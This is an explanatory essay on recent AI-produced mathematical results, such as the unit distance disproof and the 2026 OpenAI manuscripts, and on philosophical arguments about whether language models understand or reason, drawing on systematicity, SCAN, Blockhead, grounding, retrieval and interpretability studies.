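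The model found the construction, and its proof was valid but more complicated than it had to be. The proof required many primes to split, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. The nine mathematicians reduced the argument to a few pages. They also calculated a value for δ, which the model had not done, and got about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin improved this to 0.014 by sharpening every step.

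The model could repeat its success. In later tests by OpenAI, it solved the problem about half the time with the largest budget, according to Understanding AI. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, also got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central design over 15 rounds of work without internet access, but its developers already knew a counterexample existed when they chose the problem.

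Much less is known about how the model found the idea. OpenAI published only an abridged and edited version of the model's chain of thought, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that most of the published version is about looking for a counterexample. It moves quickly through many ideas and becomes methodical once it reaches the right one. Readers can't tell from an edited text how many dead ends came first, and even the complete text might not reflect the model's computation.

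### A proof or a forgotten paper

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had made a similar claim that turned out to be wrong. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful retrieval but not new mathematics.

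Two young enthusiasts made the same mistake with another problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they announced an AI solution on Christmas morning and learned within hours that Erdős had published one in 1977. In January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

The model is very unlikely to have found the unit distance result in a forgotten paper. The problem was among the best known in its field, and the mathematicians who traced the ideas behind the result to earlier work found no one who had combined them. Wood complains, however, that the model's paper left out closely related work. If a person had written the paper, the omission would suggest that they had discovered the ideas independently, but a model has probably trained on most of the literature.

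### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company claims at least partial success on roughly 9 per cent of them. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

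By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the code states the same theorem as the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, which found that the code and the paper didn't match, though the study's leader thinks the code contains a valid solution.

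The most celebrated of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all have real part 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and another proves the weaker limit of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed in October that the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the argument, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs.

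These manuscripts are therefore promising but uneven evidence. Gowers was relieved to hear that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But Leech and colleagues count only 21 per cent of the October results as counterexamples. If most of the others hold up, models can do more than find counterexamples.

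### Is a new combination original?

The nine mathematicians OpenAI asked for their views did not all praise the result in the same way. Gowers calls it a milestone and says he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Daniel Litt writes that it is the first result an AI produced on its own that he finds exciting in itself. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom thinks the result taught mathematicians something about the problem, but regrets that it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

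Others emphasize how much the model drew on existing mathematics. Understanding AI concludes that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no new technique. Devlin, in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, says the model used known strategies, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and put in the effort. Even Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new.

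These judgements are compatible, because known ideas can be combined in an original way. Lenstra used existing number-field towers to build codes, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh developed their counting argument from a suggestion by two colleagues. Mathematicians don't usually regard such work as unoriginal. If using known tools ruled out originality, most human mathematics would be unoriginal too.

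Something the model had learned must have guided its choice of which ideas to combine, because there are far too many possible combinations for blind search. This answers a better objection, which is that originality lies in seeing which combination is worth trying and that the model may simply have tried a great many. The model wrote hundreds of pages, a lot for a person but very little compared with the number of possibilities, and with enough computation it succeeded in about half its attempts. Luck probably played a larger part in the choice of problem. OpenAI tested a whole collection, and Litt thinks the model was lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly simple approach.

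Gowers proposes measuring how far a proof goes beyond what experts already know by, roughly, the length of the shortest list of hints that would let them reconstruct it. A list of k yes-or-no hints saves them from trying up to 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance proof, he thinks the list would be fairly short. It would include "look for a counterexample" and Sawin's suggestion to try fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. GPT-5.5's success with one small hint also suggests that the list is short. Gowers guesses that Guth and Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the field, would need a much longer list.

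This measure gives no sharp boundary between recombination and something more. A proof that joined ideas from ten remote fields might need a long list of hints and still contain only known parts. A clearer sign of going further would be a proof that nobody could hint at without first defining a new concept, which other mathematicians then used on problems it wasn't made for. The unit distance proof partly meets the second condition but not the first. Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers, but those techniques were adapted from older number theory.

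In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis obtained with the company's Claude model. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a second-hand Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that researchers have since verified it. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people created. But almost any proof by a living mathematician also rests on such structures, so this can't be what separates a model's work from theirs. Knowing whether the proof needed any structure that people had not already created would be more informative.

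## Does successful combination amount to understanding?

A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author understood it, so success in mathematics can't settle whether a model understands what it combines. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a polarized debate in which some researchers see real intelligence in systems that others call pattern-matching devices, with no agreed way to decide who is right. The question is hard to settle partly because the ability to combine facts and reasoning patterns is central to some accounts of understanding and nearly irrelevant to others.

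### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of human thought systematicity, and argued that neural networks could not explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

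1. There are no minds that can think one of these thoughts and not the other. This is no accident, and a theory of the mind should explain it.
2. A symbolic system explains it. It represents the thought as loves(John, Mary), which contains separate symbols for John, Mary and loving. A system that can build this structure already has all it needs to build loves(Mary, John).
3. A neural network can represent the whole thought without representing John, Mary and loving separately, so its ability to form one thought doesn't guarantee that it can form the other.
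4. Neural networks therefore don't explain why human thought is systematic.

The same contrast applies to inference. A symbolic system infers "someone loves Mary" from "John loves Mary" by replacing the name with "someone", and this works for any name. A programmer would have to deliberately restrict a symbolic system to make it accept only John as the subject, whereas a network can have such a gap without anyone intending it.

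Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks might behave systematically, since a network might run a symbolic mind much as a computer's circuits run a program. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference between behaving systematically and explaining that behaviour with a language of only four sentences, say "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A mind could store them as a list and use them perfectly. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four, because a list of three would be just as easy to store. The 2025 survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* similarly treats Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement as one about the structure of mental representations, and not only about behaviour.

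Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to get from a network. He proposed networks that multiply a list of numbers for "Mary" by another list for "the one who is loved". Such a network builds both thoughts from the same parts. Millière and Buckner review more recent studies that found something comparable in trained language models. Given a prompt in which Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, for example, a model can mark Alice and Paris with one internal code and Bob and Rome with another.

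Whether such a model is really a symbolic system matters less here than it does to a theorist of the mind, since a network that implemented a symbolic mind would presumably understand as much as any other symbolic mind.

The two-hop experiments show a modern example of the gap that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. A standard network couldn't use a fact as the second step of a chain unless it had been trained on examples that used the fact that way, and looping largely closed that gap. This is close to the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because the improvement comes from the network's design and not only from its training data. The explanation is partial, though, because looping helped much less with entities that had never appeared in any two-hop question.

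### Jumping twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions (turn left, jump, turn left, jump). The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for language tasks. The table gives the best average score on each kind of new command.

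| New commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training included only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training included only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because other training commands, such as "walk left", also required the action of turning left. The jumping action appeared only with the one-word command "jump". A person who knows what "run twice" means and then learns "jump" can jump twice, but the networks almost never could. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

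Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules. However, a network whose training included "jump" only on its own had little evidence that the word works like "walk". A person would know that both are verbs. To allow for this, the researchers added some combinations with "jump" to the training. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38 per cent with eight examples and 88 per cent with 32. So the networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas a rule would have applied to every command at once.

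*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up SCAN study in which convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers now score almost perfectly on some artificial tests that put a known word in a new place in a familiar structure. They mostly fail when the structure is new, as when phrases nest more deeply than in training, though part of that failure came from quirks in one benchmark's answer format.

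### A network that practised recombining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. The network had only 1.4 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. Each prompt gave examples of made-up words and the coloured circles they stood for. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "lug" means a blue circle, then "lug fep" should mean three blue circles. In the next task "fep" might mean something else, so the network could not rely on memorized meanings and had to learn to work them out from the examples.

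Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task. The people gave the answer that followed the rules 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. A related method reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands from 99.27 per cent to 0.22 per cent. It repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during training, which gave the network the missing evidence that "jump" works like "walk".

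The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained it on such mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The comparison also used the most systematic of ten training runs.

Lake and Baroni believe they have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, for several reasons. A network that behaves systematically doesn't explain why minds like it must do so. The network also had trouble with rules only slightly different from those it had practised. Its training languages never produced more than eight circles, so they could include "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". Even within its range, its answers could depend on irrelevant details, such as which made-up word went with which meaning. Lake and Baroni report that the method failed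 on all of SCAN's longer commands, and that it doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization the network hasn't practised.

A network can become systematic within the range it practises, but a standard transformer's design doesn't guarantee this. The remaining disagreement is partly about how systematic people are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that human generalization is also imperfect, and judges the gap between people and networks to be smaller than ever. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematicity. The people in the experiment needed only 14 examples and no practice languages, which supports that view, but they also had a lifetime of experience with language. Lake and Baroni note that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine, and that mathematics and logic take years of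 schooling. If human systematicity also depends on practice, it is less clear that a mind must have it by design.

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't mention understanding in their argument either. To use it against language models, a critic has to add the premise that understanding requires systematic abilities. Many people would accept a version of this. We'd doubt that someone understood "John loves Mary" if "Mary loves John" baffled them. Potemkins raise the same doubt, as when a model can explain a rhyme scheme but not complete one.

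### Block's giant table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine in 1981 that could hold any typed conversation. It contains a vast table of everything a person might type, with a sensible reply to each, and it simply finds the matching entry and prints the reply. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. Block used it against the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's:

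1. The machine would converse as sensibly as an intelligent person.
2. All it does is look up replies that somebody else worked out, so it has no intelligence of its own.
3. Sensible conversation is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

The table would be too large to build. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^20 different openings of 20 words. A model with a trillion parameters would have to store 100 million of them in each parameter. Good conversation on unpredictable subjects is therefore strong practical evidence against a pure table, though this doesn't refute Block, who needed only a machine that was possible in principle. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorize some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity for this and also produce text that wasn't in their training data.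 The counting argument behind Skill-Mix supports the same conclusion for combinations of skills.

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations, its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. A stored reply to the whole question would not have changed. Block's reason for denying intelligence therefore doesn't apply to that question. The model may still have looked up each fact separately, but a person who remembers that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs does the same.

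If a model combines facts to reach an answer, it doesn't follow that the model understands. Block argued that looking up whole replies isn't enough for intelligence, but he didn't argue that every other method is enough. A pocket calculator works out (7 − 4) × 7 without having stored the answer, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Evidence that a model combines facts removes one objection to saying that it understands, but anyone who says so still has to explain what the model has that the calculator lacks. The evidence also applies to only one answer at a time, since a model might work out "radon" and then recite "Yoko Ono".

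Some critics argue that a model can't do anything sophisticated because it was trained only to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. These critics confuse the task that shaped a system with how the system performs it, and they overlook later training for other goals.

### Can text alone supply meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an objection in 2020 that would apply however well a model combined what it had learned. Millière and Buckner summarize their position, which we can set out like this:

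1. To know what a word means, a system has to connect it with something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from text, which contains words but not the things they stand for.
3. It therefore can't learn what words mean.
4. Rearranging symbols that mean nothing to the system produces only more symbols that mean nothing to it.

On this view, it makes no difference whether a model worked out "radon" from the atomic number 86 or recalled it from memory. Stevan Harnad described a similar problem in 1990, in which someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary finds that every definition leads only to more unknown words. The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" has become a standard reference for the related charge that people project a mind onto fluent text.

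One group of replies draws on theories of reference by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. They held that a name refers to someone because of a chain of use leading back to that person, not because of what the speaker knows. Someone who has only overheard the name "Tesla", and wrongly thinks he was a composer, can still ask when Tesla died. Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen extend this view to language models, whose training text is full of names that people used in the normal way. Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing usage, while Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough for a name to refer.

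This may show that a model's words have meaning, but it does little to show that the model understands them. A photocopy of a letter about Tesla is also about Tesla, but the photocopier doesn't understand the letter. Lederman and Mahowald defend a fairly similar view, that models are a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from human writing. One difficulty they identify is that models seem able to invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters, and can't have inherited what those names refer to. They answer that a model does have intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour.

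Another reply, from Piantadosi and Hill, is that meaning comes from a concept's relations to other concepts and doesn't have to come from contact with things. For example, we understand "perpetual motion machine" although none has ever existed. Text is a rich source of such relations, and a model that gets from Tesla's age at death to an element is using some of them. Successful combination counts more directly as a grasp of meaning on this account than on any of the others. But if relations to other concepts fix meaning, then changing one concept may change all of them, which is hard to accept. It is also uncertain whether statistical links between words amount to the inferences the theory requires. Block's version of the theory also includes links to the senses and to action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any obvious form.

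The premise that models learn only from text has also become less accurate. Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning a model on people's preferences favours internal states that help it give factually accurate answers. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, much as eyes have the function of detecting light because detecting light helped animals survive. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to track the world, and neither would be enough without the right kind of training. Reinforcement learning on computer programs arguably goes further, because the reward depends on whether the program runs rather than on whether somebody likes it.

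Bender and Koller could answer that none of this gives a model a child's contact with rain or bread. That is true, but they then need to explain why understanding requires that kind of contact, since most people learned about atomic numbers entirely from words and diagrams.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, accepts that reasoning models often get the right answer and doubts the usual explanation. In Quanta Magazine he calls what they do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching. His case has roughly this form:

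1. Training gives a model an enormous number of worked solutions, and rewards it when its own attempts succeed.
2. A model can profit from this by stitching together text that resembles those solutions, without learning the general procedure behind them.
3. The steps it writes often don't match its computation, yet they still help. This makes sense if they work like muttering to yourself to jog your memory.
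4. Retrieval is therefore a better explanation of most of its successes than step-by-step reasoning.

He also thinks this explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reward. But clear rewards should also help a model learn a real procedure, so both explanations predict the improvement. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, thinks the company's model reasons as a person would.

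The idea of "approximate retrieval" is hard to test because it doesn't specify how far a problem can differ from the stored examples before solving it stops counting as retrieval. A student who remembers the quadratic formula and applies it to a new equation has both retrieved something and reasoned. If approximate retrieval includes fetching a general method and using it correctly on new material, nothing could refute the idea, and it no longer conflicts with Bubeck's view. It is testable only if it means that models usually lack general methods. Kambhampati appears to mean this, since he says that most of the time they probably aren't learning the algorithm.

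A model that retrieves solutions instead of applying an algorithm should do worse on problems that look unfamiliar than on familiar ones with the same number of equally difficult steps. The evidence is mixed. In Evelo and colleagues' study, replacing names with letters lowered models' accuracy, as retrieval predicts, but it lowered people's accuracy too. On longer chains, accuracy fell by almost exactly the amount expected if the models repeated one method with a small chance of error each time. Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes applied four arbitrary functions in sequence after practising only pairs, so it can't have retrieved a whole solution, though it may have retrieved the parts.

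Chang and colleagues' exact definition of pattern matching would allow a stricter test, because success on problems outside the coverage of the training data would show that a model was doing more than pattern matching. But outsiders can't work out that coverage for a commercial model whose training data are secret. They could instead invent a set of operations after a model was trained, explain each one in the prompt, and ask for combinations of different lengths, under both ordinary and arbitrary names. If the model's accuracy on single operations predicted its accuracy on every combination, retrieval could explain little of its success. If accuracy fell sharply whenever a problem looked unusual, that would strongly support Kambhampati's account.

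A model that is sensitive to wording may still be reasoning. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe work by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models had the same bias and were less confident on the problems that took people longer. Psychologists distinguish a person's ability to reason from how well the person uses it on a given occasion, so they don't conclude from such errors that people can't reason. A fair test of a model would also separate the two.

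### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to treat understanding as a yes-or-no question. They start from an idea many philosophers accept, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. In their view, a model has some form of understanding if it has and uses internal structures that capture such connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, which need different evidence.

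**Conceptual understanding** means having a single representation that unifies many descriptions of the same thing. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, whose 2023 paper Millière and Buckner class as sceptical, call concepts "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". To show that a model has such a representation, researchers need to find an internal feature that responds to the thing however it is described, responds strongly to nothing else, and affects what the model writes. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When they raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

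**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and, at its best, keeps those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. A single move can flip many discs, so a disc's colour doesn't always match the player who placed it. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network's moves were nearly always legal, even after an opening that researchers had excluded from training. Excluding that opening removed a quarter of all possible games. Simple classifiers could read from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers edited the activations to change a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

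Othello-GPT bears on the argument from meaning because it reconstructed a board it had never encountered from lists of moves alone. A defender of that argument could reply that the network recovered the game's structure but no connection to actual discs, since the same activations would suit any game with the same structure. Beckmann and Queloz discuss another objection, which is that an expert could find jet streams in a climate simulation's numbers, but nobody thinks the simulation understands them. They answer that Othello-GPT's board is easy to read, seems to be arranged like a real one, and affects the network's moves. This answer is only partly convincing, because a simulated jet stream also affects the simulated weather.

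**Principled understanding** replaces a store of cases with a procedure that generates them. To show that a network has it, researchers have to find the procedure in the network and show that it produces the answers to new cases. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, which works like adding hours on a clock. By the time the network could solve problems it hadn't been trained on, it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the rotations. For 55 + 71 it goes 126 steps round the circle, which is one full turn and 13 more, so the answer is 13. The researchers switched off either this mechanism or everything else at different stages of training, which let them track how the procedure replaced memorized answers.

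By these standards, a model that uses a bridge entity to join two facts has state-of-the-world understanding of them. A network that had learned a rule for joining any two facts would have principled understanding, at least of that operation. The networks that grokked two-hop questions come close to this, but their rule didn't extend to isolated facts.

Beckmann and Queloz call all of this crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training. They contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on a problem. They thought language models were weak at this because of the models' results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Those results predate the models of 2026, which may do better. Even a high score wouldn't show how a model had found the rules. Quanta Magazine describes a study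 by Mitchell's group in which reasoning models did very well on a collection of visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model rarely relies on a single mechanism. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball in particular more likely. Even Othello-GPT used many local rules of thumb alongside an internal representation of the board, and it seemed to rely less on that representation towards the end of a game. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

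A model's better mechanisms don't always determine its answer. Researchers have found a circuit for syllogisms that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its subject. Yet a model's knowledge of the subject can outweigh the logic. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, it follows that some apples are institutions, but a model is less likely to accept this than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. It would be misleading to conclude from such a failure that the model had no grasp of logic, or from a success that the logic had produced the answer.

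Language models seem to use partly separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model then got much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. This is evidence that some, but not all, of what a model does is recitation.

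People use rules of thumb too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can override these rules and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They conclude that a run of correct answers is a weaker reason to trust a model than to trust a person, because shallow mechanisms may have produced the model's answers and may fail on the next question. How often people override their own shortcuts is an empirical question, and the comparison may overstate how often they do.

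### What the disputes are about

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named part of their program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He suggested that they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. As Quanta Magazine's essay suggests, the advice also applies to "reasoning". We can sort these disagreements the same way, by removing the disputed word and checking whether the two sides still expect different things to happen.

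Kambhampati and Bubeck expect different results when a model faces a problem unlike any in its training, so their dispute is about facts. Other factual questions are whether an answer depended on a bridge entity, whether a network can use a fact in a position where it wasn't trained to use it, and which of several mechanisms produced a reply. Experiments can settle these questions, and have settled some of them for particular models and tasks.

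Other disputes would disappear if people agreed on what the terms mean. Millière and Buckner show this for reasoning. On one demanding account, which they attribute to Paul Boghossian, a person reasons only if they take their premises to support the conclusion. If models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, however they reach their answers. On a less demanding account, a system reasons if it applies the same procedure whatever the subject matter. Two people who hold these different accounts could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a model reasons.

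Experiments on a model's behaviour can't settle the dispute over Bender and Koller's argument from meaning, because their critics may predict exactly the same behaviour as they do. The two sides disagree about what connects words to the world, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. That disagreement would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "understanding".

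| Account | What it requires | What would meet it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity | A system that can form one combination can form its rearrangements, for a reason that lies in its structure | A network whose design explains why it has no such gaps | Networks can learn to recombine within the range they practise. Looping closes some of the remaining gaps. |
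| Block on internal process | Replies don't come from a table of stored replies | Changing an intermediate result changes the answer to match | This happened in 54 to 70 per cent of two-hop trials with three Claude models. It rules out a pure table but doesn't prove understanding. |
| Bender and Koller on meaning | Words connect with something outside language | Depends on the theory of meaning: inherited reference, relations between concepts, or training that rewards accuracy | No experiment on behaviour decides it. Current models no longer learn only by predicting text. |
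| Kambhampati on retrieval | To count as reasoning, a model must apply general procedures to unfamiliar problems | Accuracy on newly invented combinations that falls no faster than errors compound | Mixed. Some longer chains fit this pattern, but changes of wording still lower accuracy. |
| Beckmann and Queloz on degrees | Internal structures that connect descriptions, facts or principles | Researchers can identify the structure and show that it affects the answer | Good evidence for concepts and facts in large models. The clearest principles are in small networks, and shortcuts operate alongside them. |
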